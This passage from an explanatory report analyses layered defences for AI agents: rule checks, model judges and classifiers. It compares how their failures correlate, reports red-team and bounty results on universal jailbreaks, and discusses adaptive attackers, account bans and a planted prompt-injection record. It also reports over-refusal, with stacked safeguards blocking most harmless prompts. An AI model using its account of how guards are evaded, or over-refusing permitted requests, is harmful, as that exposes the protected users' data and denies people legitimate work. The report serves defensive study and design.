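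None of these tasks involved a tool call or an attacker, so the exact correlations don't carry over to guards. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that guards fail independently, even when their models come from different companies.

### Two judges compared with a rule and a judge

Yang's tests are much closer to what a guard does. They used 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as commands and database operations, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in each action's text. Four language models judged the same actions separately.

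| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Adding the rules to a judge left about a quarter as many misses as adding a second judge, even though the rules were less accurate than the second judge. Yang also expresses each result as a number of equivalent independent layers, ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges equal ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge equal about 2.1. Changing vendors didn't help much, as a DeepSeek judge paired with each of the other four judges gave 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

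These figures count an action as caught if a judge referred it to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every referral stops the action and 9.8% if none does. The lower figure is optimistic because it depends on attentive reviewers, and few testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected a dangerous command.

Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent, and a statistical test meant to show independence did not show it. Pooling the data may also make the rules look more independent of the judges than they are. The actions came from three collections, and within them the odds of a judge missing an action were 1.7 to 4 times higher when the rules had also missed it, although chance could explain those differences. The rules missed mostly cloud-computing actions, which the judges were good at catching, and this probably offset some of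 the overlap elsewhere. On a set of risky code from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap in what pairs of rules and judges missed was about midway between complete overlap and the level expected if they were independent.

### Layers that differ in kind

Unlike model-based layers, token and policy checks don't interpret persuasive text. A planted department name might lead both a detector and a reviewer to treat an email to an outsider as routine, but it can't make an invalid signature valid or add the outsider's address to the staff directory.

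These checks can also share a cause of failure. Every token check that relies on a key fails if that key leaks, and a policy check can miss dangerous actions that its rules don't cover. Yang's rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in the cloud collection, a field they weren't written for. Each judge caught or referred at least 43 of those 46. This is a good reason to keep a model in the stack, but the model is then the only layer checking actions that have no rule. If such an action could do serious harm, the policy should refuse it by default.

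Some cases are hard for every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests. They ran the same attack against the unprotected model several times and found a correlation of 0.62 between the runs. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards arose because the model complied with some requests much more readily than others. Allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards, but only 34% in a repeat with a model that refused more readily. Yang's estimates of this share for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured. Replacing one judge with another vendor's model does not reduce this part of the overlap.

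### Testing the assembled system

A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, that layer's miss rate fell by 20%. But all four judges had already caught every cloud action that the new rules caught, so adding the rules to a stack with three judges and the original rules stopped nothing new.

Layers can also change one another's behaviour. In the four-agent experiment, the Validator approved a few unsafe tasks once the observer was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a larger effect when they attacked six safeguards as a single system. Separate tests of the safeguards suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all six, but 57% did. The best safeguard had let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced this by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 expected from the separate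 tests.

The seventh safeguard, a guard classifier, let through 3% by itself. Adding the other six brought this to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### False positives add up

A harmless request has to get past every layer, just as an attack does. If three layers each independently block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

Users are better off when the layers' false positives overlap. If all three layers blocked the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 2%. Layers that differ in kind may therefore block more harmless requests as well as more attacks. A company could require two layers to agree before blocking a request, but then an attacker would have to fool only two layers instead of all three.

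The seven safeguards around Vicuna show how high the false refusal rate can become. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, including the 8% that the unprotected model refused.

| Measure, on 100 harmless prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| Worst single safeguard | 39% |
| At least one safeguard, each tested alone | 60% |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 81% |
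| All seven running together | 83% |

The separate tests showed overlap, since 60% is well below 81%. But the assembled system also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards alter the model's input, and their combined effect apparently caused these extra refusals. The prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the system should refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. However, it answered only two of a second set of 400 harmless prompts.

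Five of the seven safeguards barely reduced attack success, yet three of those five refused harmless prompts that the unprotected model would have answered. Before keeping a safeguard, a company should run the whole system with and without it, then compare the extra attacks it stops with the extra harmless prompts it blocks.

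## What a determined attacker changes

Most of the tests behind the previous section's miss rates used attacks that were chosen in advance and did not change in response to the safeguards. A determined attacker knows or learns the defence, adapts to it and can try many times. The table compares a determined attacker of the statistics system with a casual one.

| | Casual attacker | Determined attacker |
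|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Guesses that some filter exists | Knows which detector the company uses and roughly what the policy says |
| Feedback | Gets one refusal and gives up | Compares many refusals and learns from the differences |
| Number of tries | A handful | Thousands, perhaps from several accounts |
| Access | Can type to the orchestrator | Can also edit a database record, or holds a stolen token |

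Knowing how the defence works helps an attacker more against some layers than others. Anyone can download an open-source detector such as PromptGuard 2 and study it privately, without account limits. But if a rule requires recipients to be in the staff directory, an attacker who has read the rule still needs an address in that directory.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A benchmark score is an average over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works, whether or not it is on the list. If 2 of 100 listed attacks succeed, the attack success rate is 2%, but someone who knows which two work will use those. The score is therefore not an upper bound on how often a determined attacker succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

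Fixed lists of attacks also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, includes a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models scored badly on it, as OpenAI expected. A high score for Astra is mainly evidence that it resists attacks designed for its predecessors. OpenAI tried to make the test harder by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

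In a separate, adaptive test in the same document, attackers respond to Astra's answers over several turns. When they get *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without its production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of defence. The difficulty of the adaptive test also depends on how capable the attackers are.

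### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates below come from the three-layer example in the previous section.

| Success rate per try | 20 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |

A large improvement in a model can look small when measured as the share of attacks resisted. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, the average share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. At the remaining failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

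Real tries aren't independent, however. The company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected injection attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at each scenario. The average was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario had the same success rate, that 8.5% would imply about 0.6% per try, and 100 tries would succeed 45% of the time. But the same average could arise if attacks succeeded almost at once in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case 100 tries would do no better than 15. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs of one attack were strongly correlated, so repeating an attack gains less than the formula suggests.

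A determined attacker varies their attempts. If refusals reveal something about the defence, the attacker's success rate rises with practice, and after the first success they can repeat what worked until somebody fixes the weakness. The formula can then underestimate the risk, but it can also overestimate it, because defenders learn from failed attempts too.

### Account limits and bans

A ban lowers the attacker's chance of success by ending a series of tries early. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the detector flags half of all tries, and the company closes an account at the first flag. An account then lasts about two tries, and the chance of a success before the ban is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.2%. The attacker would need roughly 350 accounts for an even chance of one success. That may be only a nuisance on a public service with free registration, but it nearly rules out the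 attack in a company where every account belongs to a verified employee.

If the company closes accounts at the first flag and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%, an honest user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of losing their account. If it waits for three flags within 20 requests, an honest user reaches the limit in about one of every 1,000 runs of 20 requests, while an attacker whom the detector flags half the time almost always does. These figures again assume independence, but false positives tend to come in clusters, so the security trainer who collects examples of jailbreaks could reach three flags in a morning.

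A company can therefore respond in steps, such as by slowing the account or sending its requests to a person before banning it. In its September 2026 write-up on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI similarly describes applying more conservative safeguards to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

Account limits do little against indirect injection. An attacker only has to plant an instruction in a department name once, and every later request for statistics repeats the attack from an honest analyst's account. Banning that account would punish the wrong person. The limits have to apply to whoever supplied the text, for example by restricting who may edit the field and by tracing each alarm to the record that caused it.

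### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic's classifiers have one of the most detailed public records of a guard under sustained attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Both were trained on synthetic examples built from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. This version refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation.

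Cunningham and colleagues then had human testers attack four designs, beginning with a later implementation of that two-classifier arrangement. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
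|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe first | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests, because a rate estimated from one success is very uncertain. If the production version were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment terms between rounds. Testers made a serious effort, spending 1,736 hours on the production version, but their results don't establish that it is several times harder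 to break.

The third design shows most clearly that such counts depend on who is attacking. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning here an attack that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The count of five in 569,000 and the production version's single vulnerability therefore both need caution.

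Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. That loss matters to someone who needs months of expert guidance, but a thief who wants an agent to copy a salary table would probably not notice it.

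### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models and shares its findings with the developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of its red team, describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable recipe for getting harmful and accurate information across many interactions. His team had broken every system it tested, but the time required had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) likewise gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required for certain kinds of malicious request between two models released six months apart.

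The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in May 2026, reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The six-hour figure and the earlier seven-hour figure come from different tests, so they don't show that progress has stopped, but they suggest that a skilled team can defeat some of the better safeguards within a working day.

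Automation may reduce the need for skilled people. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Safeguards also differ greatly between companies. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by a non-profit research group, describes testing four models with 1,500 attacks each, built from publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

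| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Skill made a large difference even with public techniques. On Grok, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided ones produced 385. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and that applies to the two zero results as well, because an attacker with unpublished methods might do better.

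FAR.AI also warns that when one model refuses, an attacker can move to another. This helps someone who wants dangerous instructions from any source, but someone who wants this company's salary data has to attack this company's system. Even then, the attacker may have a choice of models within a multi-agent system, because they can concentrate on the database agent if it runs on a weaker model than the orchestrator.

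### A theoretical limit on filters

Better training will keep raising these costs, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it can end in a guarantee. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a filter weaker than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt for every possible model. The proof rests on these assumptions:

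- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its developer can query the model during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights or design when in use.
- It must accept harmless prompts with high probability, and there are many different harmless prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that a person can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time.

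Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of prompts that lead it to produce harmful output, and no filter of this kind can distinguish those prompts from harmless ones. The proof depends on the model having more computing time than the filter, which lets it uncover a meaning that the filter can't.

Ball and colleagues claim only that such a model exists, and they acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in contrived ways. But they argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have led to real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. That is a fair reason for caution, but the theorem gives no miss rate for any detector in use, so a company learns more about its own risk from a week of adaptive testing.

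A further theorem concerns output filters. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can separate the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing time than the second model. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to determine, so the theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognise. It is no obstacle to a policy check at hop 7, because it is easy to determine whether an email's recipient is in the staff directory.

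The result on prompts leaves other options too. A filter could be as powerful as the model, though it would need about as much computing power to run, and somebody would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. A guard could also use the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does. This means the probe isn't the purely external filter described in the theorem, but it doesn't prove the probe secure. A weak filter can still catch most of the harmful prompts that people actually write.

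### Four aims and the layers that answer them

An attacker who can choose a route will look for the one that the defence covers worst. Four broad aims call for different layers.

| Aim | Main answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the detector | A policy check on the action that follows | Harm that the policy permits |
| Use genuine credentials | Short-lived tokens tied to a key, and quick revocation | A thief who controls the agent or its computer |
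| Stay within permitted actions | Narrow permissions, and limits on totals over time | Misuse that resembles ordinary work |
| Provoke false blocks | Isolation of the text or account that caused the alarm | Some lost work while a person investigates |

Most of the evidence above concerns attempts to **get past the detector**. An attacker who succeeds still faces the policy check, unless both layers fail together.

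Genuine credentials that switch off a guard can be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes exempting some vetted users from its classifiers because their work requires it. One life sciences company may use up to 10,000 exemptions, and other users account for a few hundred. These figures exclude a separate product for people with US security clearances. A thief with an exempt user's key wouldn't need to fool the classifier. Anthropic considers this route unlikely but plausible. It therefore monitors exempt customers' usage and looks for leaked keys, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individuals instead of the whole organisation. It expects to grant more exemptions.

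The same danger exists in the statistics system if the guard skips its checks when the user is a manager. A verified role can justify access to more data, but the guard should still check what the account does.

Permitted actions are harder to police because no single step looks wrong. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine acceptable steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk over whole operations and campaigns. The two averages that revealed Dana's salary are a small example. The database could refuse an average if its group differs by only one person from a group in an earlier query. It would have to record queries from every user, since two analysts could request one average each. The rule would also block legitimate comparisons of salaries before and after a resignation, so somebody has to decide whether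 that loss is acceptable.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company can use the guard's strictness to block legitimate work, as happened by accident with the forged approvals in the four-agent experiment. If a suspicious department name causes every request for statistics to fail, the attacker can stop everyone's reports by editing one record. A better response is to set that record aside, tell the analyst that one department is missing, and send the rest. The guard should block the whole request only if it can't separate the hostile part from the data that the task needs.

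### What defenders can gain without a guarantee

A defence that someone can eventually beat may still be worth paying for. A thief who values the salary table at $5,000 would profit from spending $300 to get past the detector, but not from spending $14,000. If the policy limits any successful attack to sending one department average to a colleague, the thief gains almost nothing, and the cost of beating the detector hardly matters. Limiting the damage is therefore often a better use of money than improving the detector.

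The weakness in this argument is that an attacker can spread the cost of finding a bypass over many targets. Finding a bypass for a guard that 1,000 companies use costs no more than finding one for a guard that a single company uses, and the attacker can try it on all 1,000. This is less of a problem for rules about one company's recipients and tables, because an attacker has to study each company's rules separately. Some attackers also care little about money, which weakens the argument further.

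Repairing a bypass limits how long attackers can use it. If a new bypass appears on average 30 days after the last repair, and each repair takes 3 days, the system is vulnerable about 9% of the time. If repairs take 15 days, this rises to a third of the time. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

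As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against the upgraded classifiers it launched in May 2025. It pays up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100 outside testers have been active in an average month. It had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that testers reported privately, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped. Until each fix was in place, the system's safety depended partly on nobody else finding the same weakness. Anthropic also concedes that its searches of private forums might have missed jailbreaks on sale there. But many of the reported jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so one fix may also block jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

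The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 piece written in collaboration with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers adapting the software industry's system of vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. In that system, outsiders report a flaw privately so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. A company that runs agents needs a similar channel, and someone with the authority to act on reports. For the misdirected email, the response might run as follows:

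1. Revoke the email agent's access and stop issuing it new tokens.
2. Remove the planted record from use, and search for others from the same source.
3. Use the token numbers in the logs to find every message sent since the record appeared.
4. Add or correct the rule on recipients.
5. Run the attack again on the whole system, with variations, before restoring access.

How much this achieves depends on the harm. Anthropic argues that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a bypass that works briefly or degrades the model is of limited use. It says it is unsure whether a detailed plan from one session could be enough. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological and chemical risks, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" for people who need repeated help.

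Stealing data doesn't take that kind of persistence. One email can carry the whole salary table, and revoking a token an hour later won't undo the leak. Limits on such actions have to apply before the first attempt succeeds. The company can cap the number of records in a message, hold mail to new recipients for ten minutes, or deny the database agent access to individual salaries.
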